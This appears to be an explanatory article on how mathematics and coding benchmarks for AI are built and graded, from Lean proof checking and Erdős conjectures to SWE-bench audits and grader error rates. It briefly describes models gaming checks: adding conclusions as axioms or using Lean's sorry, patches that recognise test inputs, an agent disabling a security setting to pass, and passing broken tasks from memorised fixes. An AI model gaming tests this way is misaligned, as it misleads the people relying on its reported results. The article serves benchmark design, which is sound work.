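Lean is a programming language in which people and models can write mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step of a proof follows from the axioms. The kernel needs no reference solution and can check a proof that no person has read.

If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, as long as the kernel has no relevant bug. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions one such bug, but Epoch AI expects them to let false proofs through extremely rarely. A reader can also accept a Lean proof without understanding it. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman, in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), believes results that Lean has verified but calls doing so "basically an appeal to authority".

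A model can also try to cheat by adding the conclusion as an axiom, redefining a term to make the statement trivial, or using Lean's `sorry` keyword, which marks a missing step as assumed. MathArena and Epoch AI guard against this with Comparator, a checker from the organisation that develops Lean. Comparator checks that the submission proves exactly the statement in its own trusted copy, using only permitted axioms, and runs the whole proof through the kernel again.

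None of this helps if the trusted statement is wrong. For example, the Erdős–Straus conjecture says that for every whole number n above 2, the fraction 4/n is the sum of three different fractions of the form 1/x. It is still a hard problem. Someone might carelessly write it in Lean like this:

```lean
theorem wrong_statement (n : ℕ) (h : 2 < n) :
    ∃ x y z : ℕ, 1 ≤ x ∧ x < y ∧ y < z ∧
      4 / n = 1 / x + 1 / y + 1 / z
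```

The symbol ℕ makes all the variables natural numbers, and Lean rounds down when it divides natural numbers. For n of 5 or more, 4/n becomes 0, and so do 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, so x = 2, y = 3 and z = 4 satisfy the equation. For n = 3 or 4, both sides equal 1 if x, y and z are 1, 2 and 3. Lean would accept this as a complete proof, and it would be a correct proof of the statement as written, but it would not prove the conjecture. The statement needs to use fractions instead of natural numbers.

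Real mismatches are often harder to spot. *FrontierMath Erdős* reports that an earlier project searched for proofs of 353 formalised statements and resolved nine. Those nine came from seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously solved. For one of the other three, the answer depended on the definition of "density". The system disproved the claim under one definition and proved it under a second, and the question remains open under a third.

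Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow has a different kind of mismatch, in which the Lean proof does not correspond to the proof written in ordinary mathematical language. This matters to readers who want to rely on the written proof. But if the Lean statement accurately expresses the theorem, the Lean proof establishes it even if it takes a different route. The essential step for a benchmark is therefore to have a competent person check the Lean statement.

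### The burden of formalisation

Writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, Paul Erdős's claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The written proof is 18 pages long. A Lean version runs to 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), mainly because Lean's standard library lacked a deep result that the written proof could cite. The Lean version had to derive that result from first principles.

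AI can do much of this work too. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, quoted on the link blog skybrian, recalls that Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a complete formalisation on 26 June, about five weeks after the original result. Alexeev had guided ChatGPT to produce it.

MathArena's ArXivLean tests models on writing Lean proofs of results from recent papers. The September 2026 edition has 53 problems. A model drafts the formal statements. A researcher experienced in Lean then compares them with the papers and keeps only those whose proofs seem reasonable to formalise. Without this selection, models score close to zero.

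Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest on that edition with 47.2%, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 39.6% and GPT-6.1 Sol with 35.8%. GPT-6.1 Sol beat both on every ArXivMath and BrokenArXiv edition since August. Dekoninck and colleagues suggest that Opus's coding ability may help it with Lean, but the gap between Opus and Sol is only six problems, which could be due to chance.

Some low scores reflect difficulty with the mathematics rather than with Lean. One problem from March was about finding a route that visits every point of a highly symmetric network exactly once. Its proof fills most of a 17-page paper, and no model produced even a convincing proof sketch in ordinary language.

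### Problems that nobody has solved

An open problem has no stored answer or reference proof. FrontierMath Open Problems, an Epoch AI benchmark, therefore uses problems whose solution is an object, such as a graph or an algorithm, that is hard to find but easy to check. Each contributor writes a program that tests the proposed object. Greg Burnham said on Epoch AI's podcast that the bottleneck is thinking of interesting unsolved problems that can be tested this way.

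Most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement rather than an object that a program can check. The checking programs can also be faulty. Epoch AI removed two of its problems in July 2026 because their programs were not good enough at recognising correct solutions. It estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind, so a model could work out that the object doesn't exist and still get no credit.

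FrontierMath Erdős requires Lean proofs instead, and a model can prove either a conjecture or its negation. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, 652 of which were unsolved in August 2026. Bloom had criticised using them to measure AI progress, partly because they vary so much in difficulty and many of those that AI solved were obscure. For the benchmark, he picked 68 conjectures that he considered especially interesting and difficult. Each had to be a problem whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

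The choice reflects Bloom's interests, and seven of the conjectures concern Sidon sets, collections of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different. Fifty of the formal statements come from a public library that Google DeepMind maintains. Epoch AI had a model write the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them.

Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access, but it can use mathematical software and an offline collection of 476,000 papers from 2022 or earlier. In the original evaluation, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures (3%), disproving number 74 for $218 and proving number 126 for $247. The other four models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 and OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0%.

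Astra would have scored three without a correction for price. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI metered its spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which turned out to be about half as high. This let the model spend well over $500 on each attempt. When Epoch AI recalculated the costs, the disproof of number 1 came to $405, so it no longer counted.

### Five solutions and a score of two

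Epoch AI also gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different setups. Over all attempts, including the official ones, the model resolved five conjectures:

| Number | Question | Answer | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If all subsets of n positive whole numbers have different sums, must the largest number be at least some fixed multiple of 2<sup>n</sup>? | No | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
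| 74 | However slowly f(n) grows, is there a graph that needs infinitely many colours, although removing f(n) edges makes any n-point part two-colourable? | No | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | For n positive whole numbers, does the number of primes that divide their pairwise sums always grow faster than log n? | Yes | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Does every graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contain every tree with k points, if n is at least k? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $363 |
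| 571 | For every fraction α from 1 up to but not including 2, is there a two-colourable graph that an n-point graph can avoid with at most about n<sup>α</sup> edges? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $617 |

A graph here is a set of points with edges between some of them, and a tree is a connected graph without loops. To colour a graph, you give different colours to any two points that share an edge.

These five solutions cost more than $220,000 in computing, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. Epoch AI left the extra attempts out of the score because the budgets, setups and number of tries varied, and because the other models weren't given extra attempts. But they still help show how reliably Astra solves a problem. It solved number 74 every time, but number 548 only once in three attempts. Astra completed between two and five attempts at 56 of the 63 conjectures it never solved.

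The proof of number 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture from 1962, is surprisingly short. In a graph with n points and m edges, there are 2m(n − 1)! ways to list the points in order and then pick one that shares an edge with the first. An inductive argument shows that if the graph does not contain a given tree with k points, there are at most (k − 2)n! ways. So 2m(n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2)n!, and dividing by 2(n − 1)! gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2. Any graph with more edges than that must contain the tree.

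By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to the benchmark's page. All 17 solutions came after the training cutoffs of the models Epoch AI had tested by then, but future models may learn them in training.

### OpenAI's October release

The 722 manuscripts OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 solved many of the Erdős conjectures. An unreleased model had attempted about 4,000 open problems and produced solutions or progress on 372 of them, or 9%. OpenAI classed 63% of those 372 as fully solved (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026), which is about 6% of the problems attempted. Almost all the results came from one agent and one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

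Disclosing the number of problems attempted was an advance in openness. When OpenAI announced ten proofs in August, it did not disclose how many other problems the model had failed to solve, as Willison (2026) noted in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Without that figure, nobody can calculate a success rate.

The 6% or 9% still isn't comparable with Astra's 3%. The problems were different, and OpenAI's release includes partial results and proofs without Lean code, neither of which would count on FrontierMath Erdős. Leech and colleagues put the average cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result, so some results may have exceeded Epoch AI's cost limit. OpenAI included the prompts for only ten of the proofs. The release is strong evidence of what OpenAI's model can do, but other evaluators can't repeat the test on a competing model.

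OpenAI withdrew three papers from the release over a sign error, and Leech and colleagues count 14 others that needed repairs. None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code. About 45% of the papers in the release came with some Lean code, but that code does not always cover the main result. Xena estimates, in a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), that for about 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a 1960 question in algebra, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but someone who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume it did.

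### Whether famous problems should be benchmarks

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to AI companies' use of unsolved problems as a benchmark. In their declaration, published in Tao's *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), they accept that models can now solve major open problems. 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026) describes their objection in detail, in Chinese. The medallists say mathematicians value solutions mostly because they tend to bring new ideas, which others explain and simplify over many years. Companies competing to settle as many questions as possible may get the answers without this benefit. The medallists also complain that hurried announcements leave too little time to identify new ideas and credit earlier work, and they worry about how students will learn to do research.

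In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies that standards of understanding and proof have always changed. Mathematicians already accept computer-assisted proofs, as well as results like the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof is too long for any one person to absorb fully. Nguyen expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs in a similar way.

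Open problems have clear advantages for measuring AI because a model can't have memorised a solution that doesn't exist, and solving one shows directly that the model can do something mathematicians had not managed. The medallists' argument doesn't weaken either point. It is a better objection to treating the number of solved problems as a measure of progress in mathematics. *FrontierMath Erdős*, which Bloom co-wrote, largely agrees, saying that the effect on mathematics will depend on experts understanding the solutions. Bloom has already used lattices to express the disproof of number 1 more naturally, but expects that understanding the proof of number 571 and how it relates to earlier work will take some time.

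## Building coding tasks and their tests

Hidden tests can't guarantee that a program is correct the way a proof checker can for a proof, because they run the program on only some of its possible inputs. Coding benchmark makers therefore have to write tests that catch wrong programs but accept every valid solution.

Early benchmarks such as HumanEval tested short functions with a handful of unit tests, each of which runs a small piece of code and checks the result. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) introduced EvalPlus, a method for adding tests, and applied it to HumanEval. For each problem, they gave ChatGPT the reference solution and had it generate about 30 awkward inputs. A program then produced up to a thousand more by making small changes to these inputs, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. They ran both the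 reference solution and the tested model's function on every input and compared the outputs.

GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2% when the average number of tests per problem was raised to 764, because 20 of the 145 functions that had passed the original tests failed the new ones. Two open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, had scored no higher than ChatGPT on the original tests, but both beat it on the larger set.

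Problem 58 shows how a wrong function could pass. It asks for the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. In simplified form, ChatGPT answered:

```python
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))
    return list(set(shared))
```

The second line sorts the elements, but the third turns them back into a set, which doesn't preserve their order. The numbers in the original tests happened to come out in order anyway, but when both lists are [6, 8, 1], the function returns [8, 1, 6].

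Adding tests in this way also makes errors in the reference solution more harmful, because the expected outputs come from it. Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions. One, meant to recognise valid dates, rejected 31 December 1999 because of a missing pair of brackets. None of the original tests exposed the mistake, but a new test that used this date and took its expected output from the solution would have failed every correct function. The researchers rewrote all the reference solutions before using them.

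### Mining tasks from real projects

Professional programmers spend much of their time changing large bodies of existing code, which problems like these don't test. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the *SWE-bench* benchmark from changes programmers had already made to real projects on GitHub.

A project on GitHub keeps its code in a repository, which also stores past versions. Users report bugs and request features in posts called issues. A programmer with a fix submits it as a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the repository. The pull request often includes new tests for the fix.

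Jimenez and colleagues collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the 11,407 that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each fix. If the code wouldn't install, or if no test went from failing to passing, they discarded the task. This left 2,294 tasks, each with five main parts:

- the text of the issue, which the model receives;
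- the project's code as it stood just before the fix;
- the gold patch, which is the part of the pull request that fixed the problem;
- the *fail-to-pass* tests, which fail on the old code and pass once the gold patch is in place;
- the *pass-to-pass* tests, which pass both before and after, and so detect whether a change has broken something else.

On average, the issue is 195 words long, the project has 438,000 lines of code, and the gold patch adds or removes 33 lines. Finding the right lines is a large part of the work. Mining tasks like this requires little human effort because the pull requests already include the tests. But it also reproduces any imbalance in the source material. For example, 850 of the tasks, or 37%, come from the web framework Django.

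### One task from issue to verdict

One of the tasks comes from Sphinx, a program that turns comments in code into documentation. Its Napoleon extension has a setting, `napoleon_use_param`, that controls how it formats a function's parameters. A user reported that the "Other Parameters" section was formatted incorrectly when this setting was on.

Jimenez and colleagues gave the task to SWE-Llama, a model they had trained to write patches, which are short files listing the lines to add and remove. The prompt contained the issue and the full text of the files that the gold patch edits, which narrowed down where the model had to look. The model had to reply with a patch.

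The grader starts from a fresh copy of the old code, adds the tests from the pull request, applies the model's patch and runs the tests. The model solves the task only if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes.

SWE-Llama edited the correct function and handled the case in the issue, but its patch formats the section as if the setting were always on. The gold patch checks whether the setting is on and formats the section accordingly. One of the tests turns the setting off and compares the resulting documentation with the expected text. SWE-Llama's patch failed this test, so it scored 0 on the task.

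In the original experiments, the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks when a search tool chose which files to include in the prompt. Today's models usually work as agents that can open files, run commands and revise their code before submitting it.

### Screening the tasks

Flaws in the benchmark caused some failures. People write issues for readers who know the project, and the discussion may continue for weeks before anyone settles on a fix. The tests then confirm that particular fix, and OpenAI has pointed out that they can be too strict for grading other solutions.

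OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. In the issue, a user noticed that a function ignored an option called `copy` and asked whether they were missing something. The maintainers decided to phase the option out and warn anyone who used it. The hidden test requires the exact text of this warning, so a model that sees only the issue would have to guess both the decision and the wording. By contrast, in a task from the algebra library SymPy, a user reported that a function crashed on the input (2\*x)/(x-1), and the test checks that the function now handles this input correctly.

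OpenAI hired 93 experienced Python developers to find the unfair tasks. Three of them independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks and rated, from 0 to 3, how underspecified the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. If any reviewer gave a rating of 2 or 3, OpenAI discarded the task. This removed many tasks that were probably fine, but it made the remaining ones more trustworthy. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for unclear issues and 61.1% for unfair tests, and the screening removed 68.3% overall. OpenAI chose 500 of the remaining tasks, including as many of the longer ones as possible, and called the result SWE-bench Verified.

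GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one. The new set had a larger share of quick tasks, but scores also rose within each difficulty level, which suggests that much of the increase came from removing nearly impossible tasks.

The screening was mainly designed to prevent false rejections. Reviewers could mention tests that were too easy to satisfy, but they didn't rate every task on this, so false acceptances were more likely to remain. OpenAI's later audits also found unfair tests that the reviewers had missed.

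### Making the tasks longer

Most of the 500 tasks were still small. Reviewers estimated that only 45 would take a developer more than an hour, and 161 needed a change of one or two lines. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) built *SWE-Bench Pro* to be harder and to draw on a wider range of software. Their employer, Scale AI, supplies data and evaluations to AI developers.

SWE-Bench Pro has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, including business applications, and no project contributes more than about a hundred. Deng and colleagues excluded tasks whose reference solution changes ten lines or fewer, and the average solution changes 107 lines across four files, about three times as many lines as in the original SWE-bench. They also ran each reference solution through its tests several times and dropped tasks whose results varied.

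Larger changes often create new functions, which the tests have to call by name. Jimenez and colleagues dropped such tasks because a model can't be expected to guess the names. Deng and colleagues kept them and put the names in the prompt. They also rewrote each issue and added a list of requirements based on what the tests check. These additions prevent many false rejections, but the model no longer has to work out what the users need, which is often a hard part of the job.

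The best model in the 2025 paper, Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 43.6% of the public tasks. Scale AI has since published a revised version of that set.

### Tasks written for evaluation

Even a carefully screened mined task usually has a fix that has been online for some time, so a model may have seen it in training. Its tests were also originally written for that particular fix. Writing a new task solves the first problem and makes the second easier to avoid, but it takes a lot of work because an engineer has to think of a worthwhile change, make it and write a grader.

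Datacurve's DeepSWE has 113 tasks based on 91 active projects in five languages. According to Epoch AI, engineers wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted their solutions to the projects. They also wrote a program to grade each task by what the software does, however the code is structured. Each model attempts every task four times, and its score is the share of attempts that pass. In version 1.1, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the grader tests only the code that the agent has committed (saved to the project's history) and runs it in a clean environment, so nothing else the agent left on its machine can affect the result.

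Datacurve sells coding data to AI developers, so it may benefit if benchmark results suggest that models need more expert-written examples. This doesn't mean the scores are wrong, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* lists task-by-task results as public, which makes the scores easier to check.

By early October 2026, four models scored between 71.4% and 72.3%: Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The gap between first and fourth is about one task. *Beam Model Technical Report* gives DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 74.2%, so that model's two reported scores differ by more than the scores of the top four models do. The benchmark still separates weaker models, such as Qwen 3.8 Max, which scored 51.0% in the same report.

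In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the leading models with harder tasks and more detailed scoring. They work for Toptal, which hires out freelance experts and so has a commercial interest in the value of expert work. The benchmark has 100 tasks from 87 projects. The typical request is 148 words long, but the typical reference solution adds or removes 471 lines. Task writers could use AI to help set up the test environment, but not to come up with the task or the solution.

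Each grader has a list of criteria, typically ten, with weights that add up to 1. Nearly all are automated checks of how the software behaves; a language model judges criteria worth less than 1% of the total. A solution that fails a *blocker*, an essential criterion, can't score above a set cap. One that fails a *gate*, such as a ban on changing the project's own tests, scores 0.

A solution that meets criteria worth 0.85 normally scores 0.85. If it fails a blocker with a cap of 0.60, it scores 0.60, and if it fails a gate, it scores 0.

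The graders are also tested. Each must give full marks to the reference solution, and 0 to both the unchanged code and a version with only a new comment. Nearly half of the tasks also come with *control patches*, which are extra solutions for testing the grader. For 35 tasks, these include a valid alternative to the reference solution, which must pass; for 30, a cheat, such as code that recognises the test inputs, which must fail; and for 42, a lazy attempt, which must score low.

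Vrdoljak and colleagues ran seven models on each task five times in October 2026:

| Model | Score | Attempts with full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 26.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 23.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 3.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% | 3.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2% | 1.0% |

The gap between the top two models could be due to chance, but both are clearly ahead of the rest. Partial credit is most useful for separating the lower-ranked models. If only full marks counted, the bottom four would all score between 1% and 4%, and it would be hard to tell that Gemini 3.8 Flash did better than the other three. But Gemini's 40% score with partial credit doesn't mean it did 40% of the work a user needs. The weights are the task author's judgement, and an incomplete change may be useless until someone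 finishes it.

Blockers and gates reduced the marks of about one attempt in ten. Removing them would raise Opus 5.5's score by 3.7 points without changing the ranking. Their effect can be much larger on individual tasks. On a task about cancelling jobs in the Asynq queueing system, Opus 5.5 scored 0 on all five attempts, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 75.6%.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was level with the leaders on DeepSWE, but on this benchmark it scored less than half as much as Opus 5.5. The reason is hard to tell because the two benchmarks use different tasks, harnesses and scoring rules. Toptal selected the final 100 tasks because they were difficult for current frontier models, which partly explains the low scores. Some correct solutions may also have lost marks. Only about a third of the tasks include a valid alternative solution among their control patches, and Vrdoljak and colleagues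 have not yet done a planned independent audit of the graders.

Besides old pull requests and newly written tasks, benchmarks can draw on records of developers working with coding agents, as *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) does. These records show what people really ask agents to do but rarely come with usable tests, so the paper's system writes its own. It refines them using deliberately broken solutions, which the tests should reject, and attempts by a blind solver.

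### Testing the state of a machine

Programmers do a lot of work that doesn't result in a patch, such as installing software, configuring servers, processing data and training models. Terminal-Bench gives an agent a command line in a container, which behaves like a separate computer, and checks the state in which the agent leaves the container.

*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes 89 tasks, each with an instruction, a container, a set of tests and a reference solution that shows the task is possible. If the instruction were to set up a web server, for instance, the tests could request a page and check the reply. The result wouldn't depend on which commands the agent had used or how many mistakes it had corrected.

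This makes the format flexible. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) counts 16 task categories in version 2.0, including security, scientific computing and games. GPT-5.5 solved 21 of 36 sampled tasks using the benchmark's official agent software, which types keystrokes into the terminal.

*TerminalWorld* (2026) argues that tasks in terminal benchmarks often differ from developers' everyday work, so a high score may not mean that an agent is good at routine jobs. The tests can also miss harm that nobody thought to check for. For example, an agent could get a web server running by switching off a security setting and still pass if the tests only requested a page.

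### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a working program and its documentation, but no source code. The agent must write a new program that behaves the same way. It can run the original as often as it likes, but file permissions prevent it from reading the program's contents. It has no internet access and can use any programming language.

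The 200 original programs range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video converter FFmpeg. To write the tests, Yang and colleagues used an AI agent with access to the source code. It ran each original on many inputs, recorded the outputs, and kept adding tests to reach code that earlier ones had missed. The researchers discarded any test that the original didn't pass consistently or that a dummy program could pass. A typical task has 770 tests.

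This design avoids the main cause of unfair tests in mined tasks, because the right answer is always whatever the original program does, and the agent can run that program to find out. When Yang and colleagues audited the tasks, they found no test that used an undocumented option. In the projects they compared, the generated tests also ran about as much of the code as the developers' own tests did.

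In May 2026, none of nine models fully solved any task. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks. Newer models may do much better, but the scoring rule is very strict. A rebuilt program with an independent 99.9% chance of passing each test would pass all 770 only about 46% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because real failures tend to cluster when one missing feature makes a program fail many tests.

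The originals are open-source, so a model might also remember some of their code. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment but required models to use a different programming language from the original, to make copying from memory harder. Scores fell for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, as they would if they had relied on memory, but rose for all three GPT models. The researchers suggest that models are not good at choosing the language that suits them best.

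Models also tended to put a whole program in one file, with much longer functions than people write. This makes the code harder for others to understand and change, but it doesn't affect the score because the tests only check what the program does.

### Whether a maintainer would merge the code

Before merging a change, maintainers consider whether it fits the rest of the code, whether they can maintain it, and whether it does anything nobody asked for. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measured how often code that passes a benchmark's tests would also pass this review.

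Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written patches and 47 gold patches, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. The projects had originally merged all 47 gold patches, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided every merge rate by 0.68 to adjust for how strict or inconsistent the maintainers were. For example, if maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of the tasks, its adjusted rate is 50%.

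After this adjustment, they would still have turned down about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Across the five models, the adjusted merge rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test score. Many objections were about quality, such as long-winded code or a failure to follow the project's conventions. But some patches that passed the tests broke other code or didn't fix the issue at all.

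The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer can usually revise a patch after review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing code that maintainers would merge, and it thinks better prompts could solve many of the problems. The study used a small sample of three projects, and its newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The maintainers lacked some of their usual automated checks, but METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the AI patches.

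In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) made this kind of review part of the benchmark. They work for Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped write 150 tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each, and set out what they would require before merging a solution. As in ExpertCrowd-SWE, some criteria are blockers, but in FrontierCode a solution that fails any blocker scores 0.

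FrontierCode combines ordinary hidden tests with several other checks. The grader runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail if they detect the fault. It also checks that the agent hasn't changed unrelated files. One language model assesses style and readability. Another can adapt the hidden tests to the names the agent chose, so that a good solution doesn't fail over a function's name. This reduces the need for the prompt to specify names the way SWE-Bench Pro's prompts do, but a mistake by the model adapting the tests could change the result.

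In one task, the agent has to create a function called `LOG_WARNING()` and use it for every warning in a C++ program. The difference between a rejected solution and an acceptable one can be as small as this:

```cpp
// Rejected
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n";
std::cerr << "Second line\n";

// Acceptable
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n"
              << "Second line\n";
```

Both versions print the same text in the same place, so a test of the program's output can't distinguish them. But if someone later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to send warnings to a file, the first version would send only half of the message there. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote the first version and failed the blocker.

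At launch in June 2026, Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition's leaderboard has since moved to version 2.0, so these figures don't show how today's models would do. They also don't show how much work it would take a person to make the rejected code acceptable. The warning message would take a minute to fix, but it gets the same 0 as a program that doesn't work.

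The standard also depends on the reviewer. METR's reviewers rejected nearly a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged, so another maintainer of the same project might well have accepted the warning message.

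## Finding faulty items and correcting scores

Reviewers can reasonably disagree about whether code is good enough to merge, but many benchmark items have clearer faults, such as a wrong stored answer or a test that rejects every solution that doesn't use a particular name. Audits in 2026 found faults in roughly a sixth to two-fifths of the items in four well-known benchmarks.

### How grading errors change a score

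Suppose a model really solves a share p of the items in a benchmark. If the grader rejects a share r of correct responses and accepts a share a of incorrect ones, the model's expected score is

p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a.

The first term covers the correct responses that the grader accepts, and the second covers the incorrect ones it accepts. The formula equals a + p(1 − r − a), so a perfect model would score 1 − r, a model that solved nothing would score a, and the measured gap between any two models is 1 − r − a times the true gap.

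For example, if a grader rejects 20% of correct responses and accepts 10% of incorrect ones, a model that solves 90% of the items would score 73%, and one that solves 70% would score 59%. The real gap of 20 points would shrink to 14, and a perfect model would score only 80%.

The formula assumes that r and a are the same for every model, but errors concentrate on particular items and affect some models less than others. For example, a model that can reproduce the function names in a gold patch will lose fewer points on tests that require those names.

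### Over-strict tests in SWE-bench Verified

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, to find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. At least six engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

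In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of the implementation that a valid solution didn't need. One task came from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code and can also draw diagrams of it. A user wanted the diagrams to include type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The programmer who made the change created a function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests began by importing it:

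```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

The issue doesn't mention the name `get_annotation`. If a model solves the problem without a function by that name, Python stops at this line and never runs the tests below it.

In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the task description left out. For example, one SymPy pull request fixed three issues and its tests covered all three, but the task description mentioned only one, that the function `nthroot_mod` sometimes missed the root x = 0. Models often fixed that correctly and then failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% of the audited tasks had other faults.

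These percentages apply only to the 138 audited tasks. OpenAI found faults in about 82 of them, or 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. It audited tasks that o3 struggled with, where unfair tests are bound to be more common. o3 consistently solved the other 362, so their tests are unlikely to be impossible to pass, but some could be too lenient.

If no model could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the leading model's 80.9% would be close to that maximum. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, apparently with the help of details it had learned in training. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

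### How models scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI withdrew this recommendation in July 2026, after auditing the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter first examined the prompts, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents with access to the project's code then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five engineers checked each flagged task and found 249 broken ones, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

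The engineers formed their opinions before they saw the AI analysis, which makes their agreement with it more convincing. But OpenAI doesn't mention giving them any unflagged tasks, so it is hard to tell how often they would call a sound task broken. The review also would not have found faults in the 445 tasks that the filter passed.

The best score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The top model had therefore passed about 587 tasks, but the engineers judged only 482 to be sound, so it must have passed at least 105 that they considered broken.

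One reason is that some broken tasks are too easy to pass. Over-strict tests, missing requirements and misleading prompts cause false rejections, while *over-lenient tests*, which check too little of what the task asks for, cause false acceptances. The engineers identified over-lenient tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks.

This isn't enough to explain the score. A model that passed all 482 sound tasks and all 69 with over-lenient tests would score 75.4%. To reach 80.3%, it would also have to pass 36 tasks with other faults. This is possible because models can sometimes pass over-strict tests. A model might choose the expected function name by following the conventions in nearby code, or it might have seen the original solution. The 80.3% could therefore include incomplete fixes and remembered solutions as well as genuine successes, and the total doesn't show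 how many of each.

### Measuring how often the grader is wrong

Datacurve, the company behind DeepSWE, tried to measure how often graders give wrong verdicts, which a count of broken tasks doesn't show. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, Datacurve took 30 random tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and 30 from DeepSWE and ran ten model configurations three times on each task. A language model then judged whether each solution really worked.

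For SWE-Bench Pro, Datacurve reported 8.5% false acceptances and 24% false rejections. These are almost certainly shares of all attempts, because VentureBeat reports that about 32% of all verdicts were wrong, which is roughly the sum of the two figures. VentureBeat's wording suggests that the grader accepted 8.5% of wrong solutions and rejected 24% of correct ones, but the overall error rate would then be between 8.5% and 24%.

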